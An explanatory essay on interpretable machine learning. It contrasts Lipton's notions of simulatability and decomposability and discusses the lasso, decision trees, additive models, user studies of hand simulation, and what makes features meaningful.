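# Simulatability and decomposability: two meanings of a transparent model

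## What does it mean to call a model transparent?

In machine learning, a transparent model is a predictive model whose workings a person can understand. The opposite is a black box, whose workings are hidden or too hard for anyone to understand. The difference matters most where predictions affect people's lives. Someone refused a loan may want to know which facts counted against them, so they can contest an error or reapply with a stronger case. A doctor may want to check a predicted risk against existing medical knowledge.

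People who call a model transparent may mean different things. Some may mean that they could work out its predictions themselves with pencil and paper, and others that every number in it stands for something they recognise. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished these two properties in 2016, calling the first simulatability and the second decomposability. A model can have one and lack the other.

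### Models, features and weights

Most machine learning in practical use is supervised learning. A training algorithm takes a large collection of examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, and produces a model that predicts the output for new inputs. The input consists of features, which are quantities such as a patient's age or blood pressure. Quantities the model computes along the way also count as features. The model's weights, also called parameters or coefficients, are numbers that the algorithm fixes during training and that determine how strongly one quantity affects another.

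Linear regression is the simplest case. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant. Such models suit data sets with few features, like one that the statistician Robert Tibshirani worked with, which has eight clinical measures, including age and cancer volume, from men about to have their prostates removed. A linear model that uses these measures to predict the level of a protein, prostate specific antigen, has eight weights and a constant. Logistic regression puts the same kind of sum through a curve that turns it into a probability, such as the probability that a patient has diabetes.

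A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Each question compares one feature with a threshold (is the diastolic blood pressure over 150?), the answer determines which question comes next, and the last answer leads to a prediction. Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) describe the standard way to build one in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*. Starting with all the training examples, the algorithm finds the feature and threshold that best separate them by outcome, splits them into two groups, and repeats the search on each group until it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth.

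A neural network stacks many small calculations in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result to the next layer. A deep network has many layers, and large ones have billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the final predictions are good, and nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in the middle layers.

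### Sparsity and the lasso

In a sparse model, most weights are exactly zero. Features with a weight of zero drop out of the calculation, so few terms remain. The direct way to obtain such a model is to penalise the number of non-zero weights during training. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), this leads to NP-hard problems, for which no known algorithm is efficient in every case as the number of features grows.

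The lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") gets round the difficulty by penalising the size of the weights instead of their number. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced it for linear regression. Take $N$ training examples, where example $i$ has the outcome $y_i$ and the features $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ip}$. The lasso chooses the constant $\beta_0$ and the weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_p$ that minimise

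$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j| .$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the predictions. The right-hand term is the penalty, and the analyst sets its strength with $\lambda$. Some weights become exactly zero because the penalty is equivalent to capping the sum of the weights' absolute values. The region allowed by this cap has sharp corners where some weights are zero, and the best fit within the region is often at one of these corners.

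Tibshirani gave two reasons for wanting this. Shrinking the weights can improve predictions by making them vary less from one sample of data to the next. The other reason was interpretation, and he saw drawbacks in the existing methods. Subset selection, which keeps some features and discards the rest, gave readable models, but a small change in the data could produce a very different one. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, was stable but set no weights to zero. On the prostate data, the lasso kept three of the eight features: cancer volume, prostate weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Subset selection picked the same three.

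His notion of interpretation was modest. He wrote that with many predictors, analysts would often like "a smaller subset that exhibits the strongest effects". This standard requires only a shorter list, whether or not the items on it mean anything to the reader, though their meaning is hardly in doubt with clinical measurements like these.

### From "intelligible" to "interpretable"

Researchers had been working on understandable models for some time before anyone pulled the meanings of the word apart. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), dates the field to the early 1990s at least. A different idea from Tibshirani's shows up clearly in Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, who wanted users to understand what each individual feature contributes to a prediction. Their models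 take the form

$$g(y) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n),$$

where $g$ is a fixed function that adapts the sum to the kind of outcome, and each $f_j$ is a curve showing how the prediction changes with one feature. Statisticians call this a generalised additive model.

In one example, Lou and colleagues use an additive model to predict the compressive strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. The curve for cement is close to a straight line, but those for water and age bend in complicated ways, so a single slope for either would mislead. A reader can look at each curve separately, but calculating one by hand would be laborious, because in the best-performing versions each curve is a sum of a hundred or more small trees. Lou and colleagues ranked additive models below linear models for intelligibility and above them for accuracy. The average error across their test problems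 was 1.45 for linear and logistic regression, 0.95 for their best additive model and 0.84 for random forests, on a scale where an older kind of additive model scored 1.00. Random forests combine many large trees, and Lou and colleagues considered them nearly impossible to interpret.

By the mid-2010s, it had become conventional to rank models roughly by intelligibility. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) classed logistic regression and single decision trees as intelligible and neural networks as usually not, and noted that the less intelligible models tended to be more accurate.

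Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego, challenged the ordering that same year in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post on the data-science site KDnuggets. His example was a logistic regression that diagnoses diabetes. If the model has a handful of features, one can explain a prediction by naming those that contributed most. If it has a million, as can happen in genomics, the evidence may be spread across all of them, and listing the largest weights would describe the model badly. The weights also may not match intuition. One would expect sugar intake to count towards a diagnosis, but if the data also include blood glucose, which predicts diabetes far better, training will shift the weight to blood glucose.

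Lipton also noted that practitioners often process data heavily before fitting a linear model, for example by compressing many measurements into a few. Each weight then applies to a processed quantity that may mean nothing to anyone. He wondered whether the real choice was between simple models with uninterpretable features and uninterpretable models with simple features.

### Lipton's three levels

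In the workshop paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretable" referred to several distinct ideas, that researchers claimed their models were interpretable without saying which idea they meant, and that any such claim should specify a definition. He divided the ideas into two families. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc interpretation concerns what else one can learn from the model, whether or not anyone knows how it works.

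A model can be transparent at three levels, two of which are the whole model and its parts. The whole model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. The model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. Lipton treated decomposability as the same property that Lou and colleagues had called intelligibility.

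Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Linear regression is the standard example. Its error surface is a bowl with a single lowest point (as long as no feature is an exact combination of the others), so one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. This guarantee is useful for a system that retrains automatically. There is no such proof for deep networks. Their training procedures are heuristics that work remarkably well, but Lipton noted that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

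Someone can know the training algorithm and still know very little about the model it produces. A statistician may be able to prove that a million weights are the best possible ones and still have no idea why a particular patient received a high score. In the 2015 post, Lipton had already remarked that people outside machine learning who ask for interpretability usually want to understand the model and are seldom asking about the training procedure. Algorithmic transparency mostly interests those who maintain the model. Insurers are an example, since their contracts are short and they refit their pricing models often. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, warn that an updated model can differ considerably from its predecessor in both structure and predictions, and that such changes can make the experts who use it lose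 trust in it.

### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that somebody produces after training and that need not show how the model works. Lipton described four kinds:

- **Text.** A separate model generates a verbal explanation. In one system that he cites, the researchers trained the explaining model to reproduce what human players had said about their own strategy, so its sentences could be plausible without describing what the decision-making model computed.
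- **Visualisation.** Researchers draw a picture of what a network has learned, for instance by placing inputs that it represents in similar ways close together on a map.
- **Local explanation.** The explanation covers only the neighbourhood of one input. A saliency map marks the pixels of an image whose change would most affect the output, but moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. Another method fits a small sparse linear model to the black box's predictions around one case.
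- **Example.** The system points to similar cases: this tumour resembles those other tumours, which were malignant.

Explaining a model's decisions after the fact lets developers keep an accurate model even if it is opaque. People are interpretable only in this way. Lipton observed that the process by which a person makes a decision may be separate from the process by which she explains it. He cited reporting that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in college admissions had covered for racial or gender discrimination. A developer who tunes a model's explanations until they satisfy their audience could likewise end up with explanations that hide discrimination.

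In later work, Huynh and colleagues note that different explanation methods can give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. They also object that feature-importance scores don't show the rules or steps the model followed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that are interpretable by design, which serve as their own exact explanations, from post-hoc accounts, which are approximations and may be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

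### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton's best-known conclusion is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. He accepted the usual view that linear models have more algorithmic transparency. But he argued that a linear model with enough features may be as hard to simulate as a deep network, and that it is not decomposable if its features are heavily engineered. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs that people recognise, while linear models often need engineered inputs to match their accuracy. His only evidence for this trade-off was his own earlier work on clinical records, where linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent neural networks (which process a sequence step by step) only by giving up decomposability. The argument somewhat favours the networks, because his definition of decomposability requires meaningful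 parameters and calculations as well as recognisable inputs, and he did not claim that a deep network's inner weights are meaningful. His conclusion still holds in the sense that linear models are not always more transparent. A linear model with twenty weights on plain features is more transparent than a deep network at every level, but one with a million weights on processed features may not be.

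### What became of the scheme

The 2018 magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* introduced the three levels to more readers, and researchers still build on them, though not always in Lipton's sense. Huynh and colleagues use both simulatability and decomposability as design requirements for a model that biologists can check. Côté and Côté find none of the three levels adequate alone for insurance pricing. They require decomposability and also the exact contribution of each input to the price.

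Outside the scheme, "transparency" can also mean disclosure. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey on large language models, uses the word this way, to mean that the developer publishes the parameters and documentation and that users can observe features such as filters and calls to other tools. A company can do all of this for a network that nobody can follow.

Even the technical terms have changed meaning. Billa and colleagues sort their sixteen interpretable methods by Lipton's levels, but they take algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematics from input to output is open to inspection. Their definition covers nearest-neighbour prediction, which looks up the most similar stored examples and has almost no training procedure to understand. They also place the lasso under decomposability, with ordinary linear regression, because the sign and size of each weight indicate what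 its feature contributes. Lipton's 2018 version cited the lasso under simulatability. Both placements reflect real properties of the lasso. It sets some weights to zero, which shortens the sum a person would have to work through, and the remaining weights can be read one at a time if their features are meaningful.

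## What does it take for a person to run a model by hand?

How far the lasso must shorten a sum before a person can run it by hand depends on which of Lipton's two senses of simulatability is used. In what he called the strictest sense, a person can contemplate the entire model at once. In the practical sense, a person can work through every step in reasonable time. This is easier to meet, because someone with pencil and paper can work through a sum of two hundred terms without having all of it in mind.

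Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) set a stricter standard in *Interpretable machine learning*. They call a model simulatable if its intended audience can "internally simulate and reason about" its whole decision-making process for an arbitrary input. They describe this as a very strong constraint that a model can generally meet only if it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple. Their example is a list of rules, learned by an algorithm from the records of 12,586 patients, that predicts the risk of a stroke within a year for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The list has only seven lines, so a doctor could probably memorize it. The first line gives a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body). If that line doesn't apply, the reader goes on to the next, which gives 47.8% to anyone with a cerebrovascular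 disorder, and so on. The last two lines give 4.6% to the remaining patients aged 70 or under and 8.7% to everyone else.

The other loose term is "reasonable time". Lipton conceded that it is subjective, but he thought the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude because human cognition is limited. That is still a wide range. If a person with a calculator needs five seconds for each step, ten steps take less than a minute, 1,000 take nearly an hour and a half, and 10,000 take about fourteen hours. A bank clerk and an expert witness could disagree about which of these is reasonable.

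Some models exceed any reasonable limit, though. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) considers a language model with 7 billion weights, which is very small by 2026 standards. Even compressed to four bits per weight, it contains 28 billion bits, more than a person could read in a year without sleeping. They would have to read over 200 weights a second, before doing any of the arithmetic.

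### Total size and work per prediction

Lipton also noticed that a decision tree can grow much faster than the path a single case takes through it. He suggested that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction.

We can measure the work of running a model by hand by counting each multiplication, addition or comparison as one step. A linear model with $k$ non-zero weights and a constant needs $k$ multiplications, one for each weight, and $k$ additions to combine the products and the constant. That makes $2k$ steps, or 10 for five weights and 1,000 for 500.

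A full binary tree of depth $d$ has $2^d - 1$ questions, but each path from the first question to an answer passes through only $d$ of them. At depth 10, a person running the tree on one case answers ten of its 1,023 questions. Adding another level roughly doubles the size of the tree and adds one comparison per case.

A small neural network needs more arithmetic. Suppose it has five inputs, one output, and three hidden units between them. Each hidden unit multiplies the five inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative, which makes it a rectified unit. This takes 5 multiplications, 5 additions and 1 check for a negative result, so each unit takes 11 steps and all three take 33. The output is a weighted sum of the three results plus a constant, which takes another 6 steps, so one prediction takes 39. With $n$ inputs and $h$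 hidden units, the count is $h(2n+3)$.

| Model | Size of the whole model | Steps for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 weights | 6 numbers | 10 |
| Linear, 100 weights | 101 numbers | 200 |
| Linear, 500 weights | 501 numbers | 1,000 |
| Full tree, depth 10 | 1,023 questions, 1,024 answers | 10 |
| Network, 5 inputs, 3 hidden units | 22 numbers | 39 |

The deep tree takes the same work per prediction as the smallest linear model, but it is the largest model in the table by total size. The network takes fewer steps than any linear model with 20 or more weights, which supports Lipton's point about large linear models. He extended that point to rule-based systems and decision trees without giving counts.

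He did not mention that the reversal is possible only if the network uses fewer inputs than the linear model. On the same $n$ inputs, a network always takes more steps, because even one with a single hidden unit takes $2n+3$ steps, while the linear model takes $2n$. Ranking models by family is therefore a fair shortcut when they use the same features, but unreliable otherwise.

Researchers still label models by family, but the labels often depend on a limit on size. Billa and colleagues class decision trees as simulatable, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. But they capped the depth of their trees at six, so no tree could have more than 63 questions. They did not compare interpretability across families because, they argue, nobody has a consistent and objective way to do it.

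### Can people do it?

One possible measure of how hard a model is to run by hand is the number of steps it takes. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether this number predicts how well people can do it. They recruited 1,000 people online through Prolific and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order.

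The data were synthetic, with two, three or five features named with letters so that participants could not rely on knowledge of a subject. Slack and colleagues had also planned a data set with ten features, but dropped it after people took too long in pilot studies.

Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they filled in a worksheet with a line for each multiplication, a line for the total, and a formula that turned the total into a probability. The worksheet explained how to type this formula into Google's search bar. For the network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for each unit, with one page per layer.

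After answering yes or no for the first input, participants faced a "what if" question in which one feature changed slightly, for example from −85 to −89, and they had to give the model's new answer. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time on either task.

They analysed the answers of 930 people, leaving out those who failed a simple addition question or admitted that they had not fully tried.

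| Model | Right on the first input | Right on "what if" | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree's lead over the other two is too large to be chance. The gap between logistic regression and the network on the first input, 592 against 556, is not statistically significant. Slack and colleagues multiplied each p-value by 28 to allow for the number of tests they had considered, which brought this one to 1.3 (a corrected p-value can exceed 1). The uncorrected value must have been just under 0.05, so a more lenient correction might have made the gap significant. They also compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different people, although every participant saw all three models.

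The two models differed more on the "what if" question. People did significantly better with logistic regression, and their 54% with the network was no better than guessing. The difference is probably due to the arithmetic. If a feature with a weight of 0.2 falls by 4, the total in a logistic regression falls by 0.8, and the reader only has to check whether it has crossed the threshold. In the network, the same change passes through all the hidden units and may switch some of them on or off.

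Slack and colleagues concluded that trees and logistic regression are "locally interpretable", meaning that people can do both tasks, and that neural networks are not. But to pass, people only had to do better than a coin toss. If everyone who could not run the model guessed, and half of them guessed right, then about 54% of participants actually ran the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. The figure for logistic regression is low given that it is the textbook example of an interpretable model, and that the ones tested had at most five features and came with step-by-step instructions.

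### Does the number of steps predict success?

Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that people would take longer and be less accurate on models with more operations. Time rose with the number of operations for all three kinds of model, and some participants spent more than half an hour on a network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for trees. The logistic regressions and the networks each covered a narrow range of operation counts, and the two ranges did not overlap, so the study could not separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of the type of model.

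Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. They added that they had tested no other model of that length.

Their figure of 100 is not comparable to the step counts in the table above, because they counted operations by tracing a computer program as it ran, including fetching numbers from memory and checking whether the path had ended. By this method, a path through five questions takes 17 operations and a path through ten takes 32, while a person reading a flow chart makes five or ten comparisons. The size of the networks is also somewhat unclear. The paper describes a single hidden layer of three units, which with five inputs would be the 39-step network in the table. But the worksheet it reproduces has two hidden layers of three, which would take 60 steps with the same inputs.

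A deeper problem is that a count treats all operations as equally hard. Deciding whether −80 is below a threshold is much easier than multiplying −218 by 0.2, and the tree requires only comparisons, so its advantage may come as much from the kind of step as from the number of steps. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a finer measure for logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules that a computer has learned. It counts a constant as one unit for each digit or character. If the same idea were applied to a linear model, a weight of 0.2174 would count for more units than a weight of 0.2, although the number of operations is the same. By this measure, rounding the weights would make the model easier to run.

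### Longer rules and slower readers

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied the complexity of a single kind of model, whereas Slack and colleagues compared different kinds. The models were decision sets, which are collections of separate if-then rules, and the researchers wrote them to resemble a learning algorithm's output. The rules recommended food or medicine for imaginary aliens, such as dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy. As with the lettered features, participants had no prior knowledge to draw on.

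The six experiments, three about food and three about medicine, each had 150 recruits. Participants predicted the recommendation for a given alien, checked a recommendation, or decided whether a recommendation would still suit the alien after one fact changed. Lage and colleagues told them to put accuracy first and speed second.

Greater complexity generally made people slower. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time for a correct answer, and each new concept the rules introduced, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules, added about six. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference. After correction for multiple tests, the effect of extra lines was significant in only one of the two domains, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which one.

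None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), likewise reported strong effects on time and little effect on accuracy, though accuracy tended to fall as explanations got longer.

Two features of the study's design weaken this apparent support for longer models. Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who failed both sets of practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 recruits. Many of those excluded had been rushing to collect their payment, but some may have found the rules too hard, so the finding applies to people who could already do the task. The instructions also gave participants a reason to take as long as they needed. When the researchers imposed time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply, because people preferred answering in a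 hurry to not answering at all. Accuracy depends on how much time people have, so "reasonable time" needs a figure before anyone can test it. Other experiments have found that accuracy falls with length, including one on housing prices, cited by Lage and colleagues, in which longer explanations were harder to simulate correctly.

Lage and colleagues' most surprising result was that naming recurring concepts slowed participants down. When rule sets defined each concept once and then used its name, participants were slower than when the conditions were written out in full each time, by about 13 seconds in the medical experiment and 8 seconds in the food experiment. They had expected the names to help. A name shortens the rules but makes the reader look up a definition. The concepts were also new to everyone, and Lage and colleagues wondered whether familiar ones would have a different effect.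 In earlier work that they cite, intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster.

### Seven, plus or minus two

Researchers often justify small models by citing the limits of human memory. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that sparsity is often a useful measure of interpretability for structured data because people can handle at most 7±2 "cognitive entities" at once, though she adds that it is not useful in some domains. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017) suggests that models people can readily learn would use no more than seven pieces of information.

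The number comes from the psychologist George Miller, whose 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* discussed two abilities that both seemed to have a limit of around seven: telling apart values on a single scale, such as the pitch of a tone, and repeating back a list just heard. He did not claim to have found a constant of the mind. He ended by listing other famous sevens, such as the seven seas, but withheld judgment and said he suspected "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2015) writes in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* that rather little research on the numerical limit followed for about 40 years.

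Later estimates are mostly lower and depend on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of about eight digits, about six concrete words, and one or two shaded cubes. It also cites a general estimate of about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people recalled about three chunks when the task prevented them from silently repeating the words. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, how to define and measure the limit is still under debate.

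Even if we knew how many items a person can hold in mind, we could not tell how many terms a model may have, because it is unclear what counts as one item. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are hard to remember until one sees CIA, FBI and NSA. A term in a linear model has a feature, a weight and a value, and a reader might hold these as one chunk or as three. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), list other factors that may matter besides the number of chunks, including what each chunk contains and how the chunks fit together. Rules and hierarchies can limit how much a person has to process at one time. A decision tree is an extreme case, since the reader needs only the current question.

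The more serious objection is that the memory limit applies to Lipton's strict version of simulatability, which concerns what a person can contemplate at once, and has little bearing on the practical version. A person adding up fifty products on paper only has to remember the current line and the running total. Neither experiment supports a cut-off at seven for people who can see the model. The logistic regressions had at most five features, yet more than a third of the answers were wrong. In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, the longest rule sets had ten lines, and people who had passed the practice questions were not measurably less accurate on them.

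### Whose hands, and how many cases?

Lipton's definition refers only to "a person", and he does not say whether that person may use a calculator or a worksheet. Without either, almost no one can finish running a logistic regression, because the last step requires raising a number to a fractional power. With a good enough worksheet, a participant can reach the right answer by filling in blanks, with no idea what the model is doing. Slack and colleagues treat success on their tasks as a minimum requirement, so a model that people cannot run even with this help should not be called interpretable.

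The definition also doesn't say what the person already knows. Murdoch and colleagues tie simulatability to the intended audience, and research on memory gives a reason to do so. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) explains that people can use prior knowledge to form chunks. A cardiologist reads "transient ischaemic attack" in the stroke list as one familiar event, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain, while a patient may see three difficult words.

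*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* builds this dependence into a formula. It conjectures that any group of people has a largest number of rules, $n$, that all its members can understand. Suppose a learning algorithm makes each rule from one of $m$ templates, with one conclusion and at most $j$ conditions, and fills each place with one of $p$ relations. It can then write up to

$$m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

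programs of $n$ rules. With two templates, three relations and two conditions per rule, each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 54. A group that can follow one rule fewer than another therefore has a far smaller range of programs open to it. The paper offers this as a conjecture about groups, so the bound has to be found separately for each audience.

Lipton's definition also leaves open how many cases the person must be able to run. Slack and colleagues studied single cases, such as a defence lawyer confirming that a computer calculated a client's risk score correctly. For this, work per prediction is the right measure, and a tree of depth 10 does very well. A lawyer who wants to know whether the model would ever give a high score to someone with no previous convictions has a harder job. A linear model with five weights uses the same six numbers for every defendant,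 but the lawyer may have to read all 1,023 questions in a full tree of depth 10. At five seconds each, that takes about 85 minutes, roughly as long as running a linear model with 500 weights for one person.

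## What does it take for every part of a model to have a meaning?

The lawyer reading a tree of depth 10 may face a problem besides its length. Suppose one of the 1,023 questions is whether a quantity called x12 is over 0.78. Given the client's value for x12, she can answer the question, follow the path to its end and confirm the score, but she still won't know what counted against her client. The tree is simulatable for this case but not decomposable, because decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation.

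Lipton stated this requirement in a single sentence and did not discuss its clauses individually. They are worth separating because a model can have meaningful inputs but meaningless parameters, or meaningful inputs and parameters but a calculation that has no meaning.

### Inputs

Lipton's example of a part with a meaning is a tree node labeled "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A doctor knows what this measures and in what units, which she would not know for a feature labeled only x12. She can therefore tell that the threshold is odd, since a normal diastolic pressure is around 80, and she may ask whether the developer confused diastolic with systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings.

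Lipton ruled out models with anonymous features like x12, and some with highly engineered ones. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, illustrate the second kind with data on patches of forest in Colorado. Developers often apply principal component analysis, which replaces the original measurements with weighted mixtures of them. One patch scores −1.965 on the first mixture. A forester knows about elevation, sunlight and distance to water, but could not say what −1.965 measures.

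Milder processing preserves more of a measurement's meaning. The same patch lies at 3,179 metres, which becomes 0.784 after standardisation. This step subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the values are). One standardised unit is about 280 metres, so a reader who has this figure and the average can convert back. Developers also sort measurements into ranges, and the boundaries affect whether the result means anything. Ranges of equal width put this patch between 2,525 and 3,192 metres, while an ecologist would place it in the subalpine zone.

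### Parameters and the reading of a coefficient

A coefficient in a linear model is the amount the prediction changes when its feature goes up by one unit and the other features stay the same. The other terms in the sum don't change, so the whole difference comes from that one feature. If a model of blood pressure has a coefficient of 0.5 for age, then two patients who are a year apart in age, and alike on every other feature the model uses, get predictions half a millimetre of mercury apart.

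Lipton describes the parameters more loosely, as strengths of association between each feature and the outcome. The size of a coefficient also depends on the units. A coefficient of 0.5 on standardised elevation is equivalent to one of about 0.0018 on elevation in metres. Ranking features by coefficient size could put elevation near the top in one version of the model and near the bottom in the other, although both make the same predictions.

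A coefficient's meaning also depends on the other features in the model. Murdoch and colleagues give an example from the lawsuit over the use of race in undergraduate admissions at Harvard. The university's research office fitted a logistic regression in which being Asian and not from a low-income family had a coefficient of −0.418. Logistic regression coefficients apply to the logarithm of the odds, so this one multiplies the odds of admission by $e^{-0.418}$, or about 0.66. It would lower a 50% chance of admission to about 40%, and a 10% chance to about 7%. An expert report on Harvard's side accounted for some other variables and found that the effect was no longer significant. The two analyses held different variables fixed, so both coefficients could correctly describe their own models. Neither analysis established whether race caused any rejections, and Murdoch and colleagues considered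 the analyses on both sides flawed for this reason. Adding features can also reverse a coefficient's sign, as Lipton noted of flu vaccination.

Sometimes one feature cannot change while the others stay fixed, even in principle. Linear models cannot take a category such as the name of a wilderness area, so developers usually replace it with one yes-or-no feature per area. A patch of forest lies in only one area, so its value for Rawah cannot change from 0 to 1 unless its value for another area changes from 1 to 0. The coefficient for Rawah therefore has no meaning on its own. The difference between the coefficients for two areas means the difference in the prediction for two patches that are identical except for their area.

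The small neural network from the previous section, with five inputs and three hidden units, has parameters that fail this requirement, even if its inputs are ordinary clinical measurements. The weight that connects blood pressure to the second hidden unit is the change in that unit's sum per unit of blood pressure. But the sum has no name, and a change in it reaches the output only if the sum is above zero, which depends on the other four inputs. The weight therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed change in the prediction. The network has just 22 parameters, a person can run it in 39 steps, and its inputs are as meaningful as those of any linear model, but it isn't decomposable.

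### Calculations

A calculation is meaningful if its result has a meaning. In a linear model that predicts the price of a house in pounds, each feature's value times its coefficient is an amount in pounds, and so is the running total. So an estate agent could object, for example, that 40,000 pounds is too much for a garage.

A formula found by symbolic regression can contain steps with no such reading. For example, it can take the cosine of a patient's age. Age is a meaningful input and its cosine is easy to compute, but the result doesn't stand for anything about the patient. The cosine of a hillside's angle does have a meaning, because it gives the horizontal distance covered per metre of slope. The same operation can therefore be meaningful in one model and meaningless in another.

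Decision trees are harder to judge because each question, though clear, applies only to the cases that reach it. A blood pressure over 150 could lead to a higher predicted risk on one branch and a lower one on another. A reader can explain every node in plain words and still have no single account of how blood pressure affects the prediction.

### Curves instead of coefficients

A generalised additive model adds a constant, the intercept, to the value of one curve per feature, so a given value of a feature adds the same amount in every case. If two patients differ only in age, their sums differ by the difference in the age curve's height at their two ages, whatever their other features are. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

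Suppose a version built from small trees has 46 features, and each feature's curve is the sum of 100 trees that make two comparisons each. One prediction then requires 9,200 comparisons and 4,600 additions, or about 19 hours of work by hand at five seconds a step. A doctor can still look at all 46 curves in a few minutes.

Much of this work comes from the way the model is written down. According to *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), developers usually divide each continuous feature into ranges, so that the curve is a series of steps. If each feature has 50 ranges, a developer can calculate the height of every step in advance and replace the thousands of trees with one table per feature, or 2,300 numbers in total. The person running the model then finds the right row in each table, which takes about six comparisons if she keeps halving the table, and adds up 46 numbers.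 The same prediction then takes about 320 steps, or under half an hour.

None of the hundred trees has an interpretation by itself; only their sum does. Likewise, neural additive models draw each curve with a small neural network whose individual parameters have no interpretation. If "each parameter" in Lipton's definition includes the numbers that define each curve, then none of these models is decomposable. He can't have intended that, since he equated decomposability with the intelligibility that Lou and colleagues claimed for additive models. He must have counted the whole curve as a part.

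Even a whole curve needs some care. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that one can raise one curve by any amount $\Delta$ and lower another by the same amount without changing a single prediction:

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) = \big(f_1(x_1) + \Delta\big) + \big(f_2(x_2) - \Delta\big).$$

The height of the age curve at 70 therefore has no meaning on its own, but the difference between its heights at 70 and 50 does. Developers can make individual heights meaningful by subtracting each curve's average over the data and adding it to the intercept. A height of 0.3 at age 70 then means 0.3 above the average contribution of age, though readers need to know this convention to interpret it correctly.

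Additive models also leave out interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. To gain accuracy, developers often add terms for pairs of features, which they can display as heatmaps. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs. Each heatmap may be readable, but a single curve no longer describes the effect of a feature that appears in several of them.

### Whose intuition counts?

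As with simulatability, Lipton didn't say which person he had in mind, and Zytek and colleagues show how much this matters. They helped introduce explanations for a model that scores reports of possible child abuse from 1 to 20 to help social workers decide which to investigate. The model was a linear regression fitted with the lasso, with over 400 features that people had written by hand in ordinary language. In user studies, most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from the features, and much less from the type of model or explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to them unrelated to the risk.

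Zytek and colleagues drew on this and four other projects to list properties that a feature may need. The examples below are theirs.

| Property | What it requires | A feature that has it | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | The reader can tell what the words refer to | log(humidity) | x12 |
| Human-worded | The wording is natural to the reader | Gender: male | Gender is male: TRUE |
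| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity the reader can reason about | Age | log(humidity) |
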